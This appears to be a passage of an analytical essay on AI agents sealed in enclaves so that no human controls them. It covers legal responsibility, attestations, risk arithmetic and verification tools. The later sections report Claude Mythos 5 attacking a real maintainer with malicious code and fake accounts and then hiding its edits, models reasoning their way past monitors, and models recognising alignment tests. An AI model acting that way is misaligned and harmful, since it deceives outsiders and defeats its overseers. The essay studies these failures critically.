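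The agent's share in authoring its aims doesn't necessarily grow when the developer's share shrinks. Some of the authorship may belong to strangers on Moltbook, to the people who wrote OpenClaw's template, or to the company that trained the model. On the philosopher Mickelson's account, Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself in the way freedom requires, whether or not the universe is deterministic. An agent that edits its own file doesn't create itself in that way either, because each edit comes from a model following the previous version, and somebody else wrote the first. Neither do people, and Mickelson concludes that free will is impossible. Someone with a less strict standard could say that an agent gradually becomes the author of its aims as it revises them in response to experience. That seems reasonable if the agent's edits respond to good reasons, but much less so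 if it drifts at random.

### Launching something that nobody can stop

The opposite argument is that giving up control makes a developer more answerable, because the decision to give it up is also the developer's. For example, two developers might run identical agents that each attack somebody about once every ten days. One developer shuts their agent down after the first attack. The other has made theirs impossible to stop for 100 days, and it attacks about ten times. The second developer could not have stopped the last nine or so attacks, but that is because they chose to give up the ability to stop the agent.

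*The Start Button Problem* (2025) bases human responsibility on the fact that a machine needs an outside input to start and cannot object to it. This identifies a responsible person for almost any agent, but not how much they have to answer for, because it doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. *Acting with AI* (2026), a legal analysis, is more useful for an agent like Rathbun because it asks how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

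By that standard, Rathbun's operator is responsible for a good deal even if their account is entirely true. They told the agent not to consult them and let it publish without review. *No One to Blame* observes that the attack came too soon after the code was rejected for any human to have intervened. That may excuse the operator for not preventing publication, but it doesn't excuse them for failing to stop the agent over the next six days, when they could have.

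A comment posted from the agent's account defended the operator by asking what anyone could do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The operator could have required approval before each post, removed the agent's access to the blog, or switched the agent off. The question would be fair if the agent were sealed, and the developer of a sealed agent should have asked it before launch.

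Giving up control can also be the responsible choice. A developer might do it to protect users from the developer's own temptation to tamper, or from someone who could threaten the developer into tampering. A developer who first tests the agent thoroughly, limits its tools and sets an end date is less to blame for what it does than one who keeps full control and never checks on it. TEE_HEE, for example, had an end date set after seven days.

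The argument from self-editing and the argument from launching can both be right, because the first is about who chose the agent's aims and the second is about who answers for the harm. After an agent has spent a year rewriting itself, its aims may owe little to its developer, but the developer is still the person who launched it. Parents stop answering for a grown child largely because the child can answer instead, by apologising sincerely, paying for the damage, or accepting punishment. Shambaugh objects that an agent like Rathbun is ephemeral, editable and endlessly copyable, so nobody can correct its behaviour. Until an agent can answer for the harm it does, its developer remains answerable, even as the developer's other claims to authorship weaken.

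An answerable person is little help to the victim if nobody can find them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the victim usually sees the harmful act but not the account behind the agent, while the company that supplies the model has logs linked to that account but can't easily tell which of its many sessions produced the act. Rathbun's operator made tracing harder by spreading the work over several companies. If a developer runs the model inside an enclave, no model company has any logs. A developer's name in the attestation would not be enough without a signature from a key already known to be the developer's.

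## Legal responsibility after control is given up

Once a victim has found the developer of a sealed agent, the developer may show the court an attestation and argue that nobody controlled the agent when it caused the harm. This is a direct defense against a claim that the developer ordered the act, but a weak one against a claim that the developer launched something dangerous. A victim who can't see inside the enclave will usually find the second claim easier to prove.

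### California's AB 316

California lawmakers addressed the argument in AB 316, which added one section to the state's Civil Code. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0 and that the bill became law on 13 October 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

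The act doesn't make developers liable for everything their agents do. The person suing still needs a ground for the claim, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

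Suppose a sealed agent reviews restaurants and falsely posts that a café in Oakland poisoned its customers. The café sues the developer for launching the agent carelessly. The developer can't argue in its defense that the agent made up the story by itself. It can argue that a rival café planted a false memory in the agent, or that nobody could have foreseen such a post, though the second argument is hard to believe when the agent is a language model.

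An attestation that the agent acted alone is most useful for arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the act rules out that argument. The attestation can also weaken the arguments the act permits. If the enclave kept everyone else out of the agent's code and files, the developer has fewer people to blame, and the most likely remaining causes are the agent's design and what it read. To blame the rival café for the post, the developer would need a log of what the agent read.

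A developer might try to rephrase the forbidden argument as one about causation, claiming that nothing they did after launch caused the harm. The café would reply that the launch caused it. The act has been in force for less than a year, and it isn't clear how strictly courts will distinguish between the two arguments.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim has to prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and its developer counts as the manufacturer.

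Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 specifies that the rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so the new rules would not cover TEE_HEE, which ran in 2024.

The new rules also leave out much of what agents do. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. The Oakland café could not have claimed for lost trade. The rules do not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would exempt many hobbyists.

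For agents covered by the rules, the date when the defect arose matters a great deal. A company might, for example, sell a sealed agent that tidies family photo collections.

**A defect present at release.** The agent's code treats any two photos taken in the same second as duplicates and deletes one. Before launch, the company destroyed its only means of updating the agent. Fourteen months later, a customer loses 400 photos. The company is liable because the fault was in the product when it went on sale, and giving up control does not exempt it. If the company's records include an attestation made in the week of the loss, it helps the customer by showing that the code had not changed since release.

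The company could avoid liability if it proved that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but ordinary testing would have found this one. Member states may also keep or introduce rules that remove this defence, within limits.

**A defect that arises while the maker still has control.** This time the code works well at release. Ten months later, a phone maker changes how its phones label pictures, and the agent starts to mistake new photos for duplicates. A manufacturer is normally exempt if it proves that the defect probably arose after release. But it loses that exemption if the defect is due to a lack of updates needed for safety and supplying them was within its control. Under the directive, control includes being able to supply updates, directly or through someone else. A company that could have sent a fix and didn't is therefore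 liable, even if it did nothing to the agent after release.

If the company had destroyed its update key before launch, it could argue that the new defect arose after the agent left its control. Proof of lost control would help a developer most clearly in this case, and the developer could supply it with an attestation combined with a reading of the source code.

The customer would still have a good reply, because a court has to consider the product's design, its foreseeable use and the other products people can be expected to use with it. Phones change all the time, so a photo agent that nobody can repair may have been unsafe on the day it went on sale. The developer also can't simply say that the agent learned the dangerous behaviour after release, because the court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, which the company built in before release.

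"Control" also extends beyond holding keys to authorising the integration or supply of a component, which can be a digital service that the product needs to work. If the fault lay in a rented language model that the company had built into the agent, the customer could argue that the model was within the company's control even though the company could no longer change anything. These provisions are too new for a court to have decided the point.

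Sealing the agent's records creates another problem for the company. Once a customer has presented a plausible case, the company must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, or the court will presume that the product was defective. Logs that nobody can take out of the enclave are arguably not at the company's disposal. But a court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut that presumption, but the evidence it needs could be in the sealed logs.

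### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

The nearest precedent for giving up control is Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The programs, called smart contracts, run automatically. Many users pay the same fixed amount into a pool, and each receives a secret password that they later use to withdraw that amount to a different account. The developers could still alter the pools when they uploaded them in 2019. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty contracts, including the pools, could never be changed or removed.

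In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, November 2024) a federal appeals court held that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The law allowed OFAC to block the property of foreign nationals and entities, but the court found that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property. It reasoned that nobody could control the contracts or exclude others from using them, according to the law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*.

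That ruling protected the code but did not change its developers' legal position. Prosecutors had charged one of them, Roman Storm, in August 2023, and they continued the case after the ruling. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) lists three conspiracy charges: to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate sanctions. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and reached no verdict on the other two. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the business moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds.

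The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges and that the judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027. When she set that date in late August 2026, she had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal.

Parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed, so Storm's prosecution doesn't clearly show what happens to someone who gives up all control. To avoid leaving a trace, many users had middlemen pay their transaction fees. A changeable contract kept the register of these middlemen, collected a fee on most of their transactions, and passed it to people who had locked up a Tornado Cash token. A developer who seals an agent but keeps an income from it, or a say in the services around it, would be in a similar position.

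The two cases support fairly few conclusions about AI agents. *Van Loon* is a ruling about the word "property" in sanctions law. A developer can't use it to argue that unchangeable code has no responsible author, and it doesn't make the code a legal person that could be sued instead. It may not cover most sealed agents, because the case concerned code that nobody could remove from a network of independent computers, whereas a sealed agent usually runs on a machine that somebody can unplug. BCLP thinks the reasoning would not apply to groups that retain some control over their networks. TEE_HEE's release of its passwords after seven days would be an obvious obstacle to applying the ruling to it.

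Agents also make choices, unlike a pool, which returns the same amount to anyone with a valid password. BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) notes that the court also found an unchangeable smart contract to be neither a legal contract nor a service. An agent that picks investments for its users looks much more like a service, and a court could reasonably treat it as one even if nobody can change its code.

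The ruling gives developers a reason to make code impossible to change, while other laws discourage this. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation requiring that certain organisations' smart contracts "be capable of upgrade or amendment". Complying could remove their protection under *Van Loon*. There are good reasons to keep code repairable. On 6 December 2026, Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that a cryptographic system used by Tornado Cash is vulnerable to attack with today's computers. Nobody can repair the Tornado Cash pools, and the foundation urged users to withdraw their money.

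### Copyright is a separate question

Courts may also have to decide who owns what an agent writes. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For a sealed agent, that would probably be the developer, who made the arrangements before giving up control. The British government consulted in December 2024 on abolishing this rule, so it may no longer be in force.

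In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. The court didn't decide whether Thaler could have claimed authorship himself, because he had raised that argument too late.

Neither rule determines who is liable for harm. The Oakland café could have a claim against the developer over a false post even if no one owns the copyright in that post in the United States.

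### What an attestation is worth as evidence

Courts already accept technical evidence about who was behind a computer system. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court found the forensic evidence linking a man to another cryptocurrency mixer reliable enough to uphold his conviction. Defence lawyers dispute such links. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* describes a trial over the theft of about $53 million in which the defence argued that prosecutors could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard".

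An attestation is evidence on that question. In a US federal court, a party can authenticate a computer's output by describing the process behind it and showing that the process produces accurate results. For an enclave, an expert would have to explain to the court the seven premises behind the claim that no human controls the agent. The other side would surely ask who had physical access to the machine, because physical access can be enough to forge an attestation.

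Even an imperfect attestation could be enough in court. In the earlier example with seven premises, the chance that no human controlled the agent was 70%. That is too low for a reader who wants to be sure, but most civil disputes are decided by what is more likely than not. In a criminal trial, a developer accused of sending the agent an order needs only to raise a reasonable doubt that they sent it. The court would weigh the attestation against the other evidence, though, and a payment to the developer an hour after the post could easily outweigh it.

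The same attestation can also be evidence against the developer. If the published code posts any message signed with the developer's key, and the log contains a signed order for the harmful post, the attestation links the post to that key more firmly than an ordinary login record would. The developer would then have to argue that somebody stole the key.

An attestation can help prove that the developer sent no order or could not have supplied an update, but it defeats a claim only if the claim disputes one of those points. Against a claim that the developer was careless to launch the agent, they would do better to produce the tests they ran beforehand and their reasons for giving up the means to stop it.

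## Why independence is not alignment or trustworthiness

A proof that nobody controls an AI agent doesn't show how the agent is likely to behave, which people need to know when deciding whether to rely on it. A court looks at a developer's tests for the same information. An agent is aligned if its aims and conduct are what the people it affects could reasonably want. To be trustworthy for a task, it must also be competent at that task. An agent that takes orders from nobody may be neither aligned nor trustworthy.

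### One kind of proof for good and bad programs

Suppose two sealed agents read river gauges and post flood warnings. One is prompted to warn people early, and the other to stay quiet until water reaches the houses, so as not to lower property prices. Neither program accepts commands, nobody holds the password to either account, and both enclaves produce valid attestations. If the measurement covers the prompts, the two hashes differ, but they don't show which prompt is better. A verifier who checks only whether somebody controls the agent gets the same result for both.

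The same gap exists for privacy. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a photo-storage service that runs in an enclave. Even with proof that the service's code is unaltered, users still have to find out whether that code guarantees privacy or guarantees that the company keeps all their data.

By Bayes' rule, a proof changes the odds that an agent will behave well of its own accord as follows:

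new odds = old odds × P(proof | good agent) / P(proof | bad agent).

If developers are as likely to seal a bad agent as a good one, learning that an agent is sealed doesn't change the odds that it is good. The odds would change if one kind of developer sealed agents more often. For example, if half of careful developers did so and only a quarter of careless ones, odds of 4 to 1 that an agent's developer is careful would rise to 8 to 1. But fraudsters also have a reason to seal agents, because appearing neutral attracts money. Nobody has counted how often careful developers or fraudsters do this, and any change in the odds would come from who chooses to use enclaves, not from what the attestation certifies.

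Control and conduct can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Behaves well | Behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody controls it | A shop's assistant gives correct refund advice, and the owner corrects it when it slips | A trading agent recommends a token because its developer, who owns some, told it to |
| Nobody controls it | The sealed flood agent warns people early | The sealed flood agent stays quiet to protect property prices |

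### When sealing lowers the risk

Independence rules out one cause of bad conduct, an operator who misuses the agent. It also removes the operator who would have corrected the agent's mistakes, so the overall risk can rise or fall.

Suppose 200 neighbours pool their savings and let an agent invest the money. All the figures here are invented. In a given year, there is an 8% chance that the operator abuses the agent, for instance by making it send them the money. There is a 10% chance that the agent does serious harm through a fault of its own, such as putting everything into a fraudulent token, but an operator would catch six in ten of these faults in time. Treat the causes as exclusive, meaning that abuse and a fault never happen in the same year, so that one can simply add their probabilities. With an operator, the risk of serious harm is

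8% + 10% × 0.4 = 12%.

Sealing the agent removes the 8%, but it also removes the operator's corrections, so the agent's own faults now cause harm in the full 10% of cases. The neighbours are slightly better off with the sealed agent. If the operator is more honest and the chance of abuse is only 1%, the risk with an operator is

1% + 10% × 0.4 = 5%,

and sealing the agent doubles it to 10%.

More generally, let a be the chance of abuse, f the chance of a fault, and c the share of faults that the operator would catch. Sealing lowers the risk if

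a > f × c,

which in this example means a chance of abuse above 6%. So sealing helps when the operator is a bigger danger than the faults they would have corrected. An anonymous developer who launched a token last month may well be above that line. A regulated fund manager with an outside auditor is probably far below it.

These sums treat all harms as equally bad, and the answer can change if they aren't. Suppose an abusive operator takes the whole pool, while a fault loses a quarter of it. With an 8% chance of abuse, the expected loss is 9% of the pool with an operator and 2.5% without one. With a 1% chance of abuse, it is 2% with an operator and 2.5% without, so even an operator this honest reduces the expected loss only slightly.

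The seal may also fail. A developer who secretly keeps a way in can still steal, but can't openly correct the agent's mistakes without revealing their access. If the chance of a hidden way in is p, the risk from the supposedly sealed agent is 10% + 8% × p. Once p is above 25%, that exceeds the 12% risk from an agent with a declared operator, and a neighbour should prefer the agent with the declared operator.

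### Credible commitment

One argument for sealed agents is that they allow some arrangements that would otherwise never start because nobody believes the person in charge will keep their word. If neighbours fear that the operator of a shared fund will run off with the money, they won't join, and the fund won't exist. If a sealed agent holds the money and the operator can't touch it, the neighbours can believe the operator's promise not to take it.

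There is a demand for such promises. Grigor and colleagues write that developers present some agents as neutral parties that settle disputes, invest shared money or run a company in public. The people who depend on such an agent can't each run it themselves, so whoever controls the machine it runs on can take advantage of them. Grigor and colleagues mention developers who impersonated their agents, and allegations that people manipulated an agent into approving salary payments.

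How much the argument proves depends on what the agent has committed to and whether the commitment is in its code or its prompt. If the sealed code pays each neighbour their share on 1 December and can send money to nobody else, the neighbours can read those lines and rely on them. If the prompt tells the model to invest prudently, sealing ensures only that nobody, including the operator, will change that instruction. The model may still misjudge what is prudent, or a stranger's message may persuade it to do something else, so sealing makes the promise of prudent investment no more credible.

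Credibility also helps people with bad intentions. A blackmailer could seal an agent that will publish stolen files on Friday unless the victim pays. The blackmailer could then truthfully say that nobody can call it off, which makes the threat more frightening than an ordinary one.

A developer can often get much of the benefit without giving up all control. The code might let the operator pause the agent but not spend the money or change the instructions. An operator with only that power could still do some harm, for instance by pausing the agent just as the neighbours want to withdraw. If that reduced the chance of abuse from 8% to 2% and the operator still caught six faults in ten, the risk would be

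2% + 10% × 0.4 = 6%,

half the risk with full control and well below the 10% of the sealed agent. Such an agent couldn't truthfully advertise that no human controls it, but the neighbours would have good reason to prefer it.

### What a company and its reviewers could establish

The 10% for the agent's own faults is the hardest number in the sum to estimate for a real agent. Even the company that trained the model can't estimate it with much confidence.

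Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to support its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It says that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment affecting all their behaviour, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a secret loyalty, is low. A proof that a model takes no orders wouldn't establish any of the eight. According to two of the claims, the company would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. The report describes how the company monitors its models and blocks their actions, but sealing an agent can remove those safeguards.

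Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

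METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and did no testing of their own for the review, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. A verifier of a sealed agent usually has even less information, since few developers write such a report about their agent.

An agent's limited capability is reassuring only while it lasts. A sealed agent that runs its own fixed copy of a model won't become more capable through an upgrade. An agent that uses a model hosted by an outside provider, as TEE_HEE did, could become more capable as soon as the provider replaced the model, and its attestation would look the same.

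Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers haven't agreed on how to test whether an AI system would try to escape human control as its abilities grow. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training made the models better behaved or only taught them to do well on the tests.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did without orders

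The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had much better access when it investigated an attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models cybersecurity challenges set in simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

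In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The instructions matter in judging this behaviour. AISI had asked the agent to retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag) from the simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on so that the agent could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told the agent not to use the open internet against others or not to manipulate people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task's intended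 scope.

Mythos 5 therefore didn't defy an explicit ban. But nobody told it to deceive anyone, and in some runs it acted this way even though it had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI explains that it hadn't been clear before that a model with alignment training needed such a ban.

AISI's later account of the investigation (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits people have given it. If only the developer's intentions count, an agent that reliably cheats customers for the developer is aligned by this definition, even though the customers could not reasonably want this. Mythos 5's attack is a failure by either standard, because neither AISI nor the maintainer wanted it.

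Mythos 5 wasn't independent, since AISI could stop it at any time, and stopping it was useful. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The testing team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI caught the fault, but only after three days, and through a general alarm rather than one designed to monitor the test. If the agent had been in an enclave, AISI could still have cut the power. But its staff couldn't have read what the agent was doing unless the sealed code released a log, so they might not have known there was a reason to shut it down.

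### What the investigators could not settle

For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the complete transcripts and the model's full written reasoning, and could replay the incident after changing what the model knew. When an agent's transcript grows too long, the system replaces it with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated replies so that it couldn't affect the real internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and within the scope of its task.

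Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 statements added. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They acknowledge that such a ban would normally be in the system prompt or the user's instructions, where a model might take more notice of it. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

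Interviewing a sealed agent is not enough to assess it, because the agent may give the right answer about what it should do and then do something else in the middle of a long task.

Reading the model's reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5 often claimed, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and whenever one appeared, it supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning, and it makes a model harder to monitor. They cite a separate incident involving Mythos 5, where Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning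 would have justified its actions.

Eight models were tested in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, tried in 0.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Even a score of zero is ambiguous. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than the harm it might do, so it might attack if attacking were easier. The newer Anthropic models usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but they also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising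 a test. GPT-6 Astra's high score is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The scenarios all involved difficult cybersecurity challenges, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often an agent that posts flood warnings would misbehave. But if investigators with this much access can't determine why a model behaved well, an outsider with only an attestation and a feed of public posts certainly can't.

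### Proofs that cover more than control

Enclaves can also produce evidence about how an agent behaves. Four approaches go further than proving that certain code is running:

| Evidence | What it applies to | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | One reply | A published safety filter checked it |
| Attestable audit | The model in use | It passed a particular audit |
| Property attestation | A model | It got a particular score on a fixed test |
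| TRACE record | One agent's activity | Which software, policies and tools were involved |

### Proof-of-guardrail

In March 2026, Jin and colleagues introduced proof-of-guardrail, which lets a developer prove that an agent's replies went through a public filter, or guardrail, while keeping the agent private. They ran an OpenClaw agent as a chatbot on Telegram, a messaging service, from an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Anyone talking to it could ask for the proof in the chat.

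Verification detected all the simulated tampering, and the slowdown was modest. Filtering and replying took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave. In the slowest comparison, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.05, and producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for a small ordinary one, because the whole filtering system had to fit in protected memory.

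The filter itself was much less reliable than the proof. One of the two filters was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. When it flagged a message as unsafe, it was right 59% of the time (its precision), and it caught 54% of the unsafe messages (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56,

where 1 would be perfect. The published rates imply that about 230 of every 1,000 test messages were unsafe. The filter would catch about 124 of these and miss 106, and it would also flag about 85 harmless messages. If the 1,000 messages were an agent's replies, those 106 unsafe ones would reach readers, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it.

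Of the two filters Jin and colleagues tested, the one that checked facts by searching the web did better, with an F1 of 0.76 at spotting false statements. The researchers warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that verifiers insist on filters that the wider community has tested and judged to be good practice, since most users can't judge a filter from its code.

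In these tests, Llama Guard 3 also ran outside the enclave, and the sealed program reached it through OpenRouter, the go-between that TEE_HEE used. The proof establishes that the program requested a verdict and acted on the response, but not that the response came from Llama Guard 3. Running the filter inside the enclave would solve this but require a larger, more expensive machine.

A good filter could still do some of the operator's work. If it caught 54% of the savings agent's serious faults, the sealed agent's risk would fall from 10% to 4.6%, slightly below the 5% for an agent with an honest operator. Llama Guard 3 wouldn't achieve that, because it looks for harmful text, and an instruction to buy a fraudulent token can be worded harmlessly. A line of code that limits any one investment to 5% of the pool would protect the neighbours better, and they could check it themselves. Also, once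 somebody discovers wording that gets past a sealed filter, that wording will keep working unless the code allows updates.

### Attestable audits and property attestations

Jin and colleagues compare their system, which uses a filter to check each reply, with the attestable audits that Schnabl and others proposed in 2025. An attestable audit examines a model before anyone uses it, then proves to users that they are talking to a model that passed a given set of tests. This prevents a developer from showing auditors a well-behaved model and then running a different one. Jin and colleagues see an advantage in their approach because a developer can adopt a filter that others have already tested, without repeating a full audit.

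Proof that the audit took place doesn't make it a good audit. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would attack outsiders in real use, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 10% of the time, a pass reduces the suspicion to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If it recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the same pass reduces the suspicion only to

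(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

The signed result would be the same in both cases. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer models often suspect they are being tested, which makes the 18% a realistic worry, though nobody knows the true rate for any model.

In property attestation for AI models, an enclave signs a model's score on a fixed test together with the model's hash. Researchers have used this approach, which overlaps with attestable audits, for accuracy, fairness and safety scores. Jin and colleagues note that it takes far less computing than a cryptographic proof of the same result. The score alone doesn't show which model an agent is using, so the verifier has to check that the signed hash matches the model in the running agent.

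A property attestation could help reveal hidden favouritism. The developer of a sealed agent could test inside an enclave whether the model favours the developer's company over a competitor, and publish the signed result. Readers would then know that the developer hadn't invented the figures. But a developer who knows the questions in advance can train the model to answer only those questions fairly, which is a deliberate version of the problem Cotra describes. An independent party would therefore have to write a large pool of questions that the developer hadn't seen, and the enclave would have to draw fresh questions from it.

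### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open standard for recording what an agent did. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave technology, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, announced that it would govern the standard independently of any vendor.

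A TRACE record links the machine's attestation to the software that ran, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. Poireault compares it to a tamper-resistant receipt. TEE_HEE's quote named the account and identified the launch code, but recorded nothing about the following week. Developers downloaded the TRACE software nearly 135,000 times within ten weeks of its introduction in June. That suggests interest, but downloads don't measure how many agents produce these records.

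OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, accepts that people may not always be able to predict how AI models reason, but argues that TRACE lets them control what agents may do and prove what the agents did. That is a sensible aim, but a record that an agent followed its policy is only as reassuring as the policy. AISI's test had no rule against using the internet to target outsiders, so an accurate record of Mythos 5's attack could have listed open internet access among the permitted tools and reported no violation.

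The record might still have helped, because somebody reading the list of the agent's tools as it grew could have noticed Tor before 28 July. A sealed agent could publish such a list. Readers who saw the savings agent buying a fraudulent token could raise the alarm, but they could save the money only if the code let somebody pause the agent.
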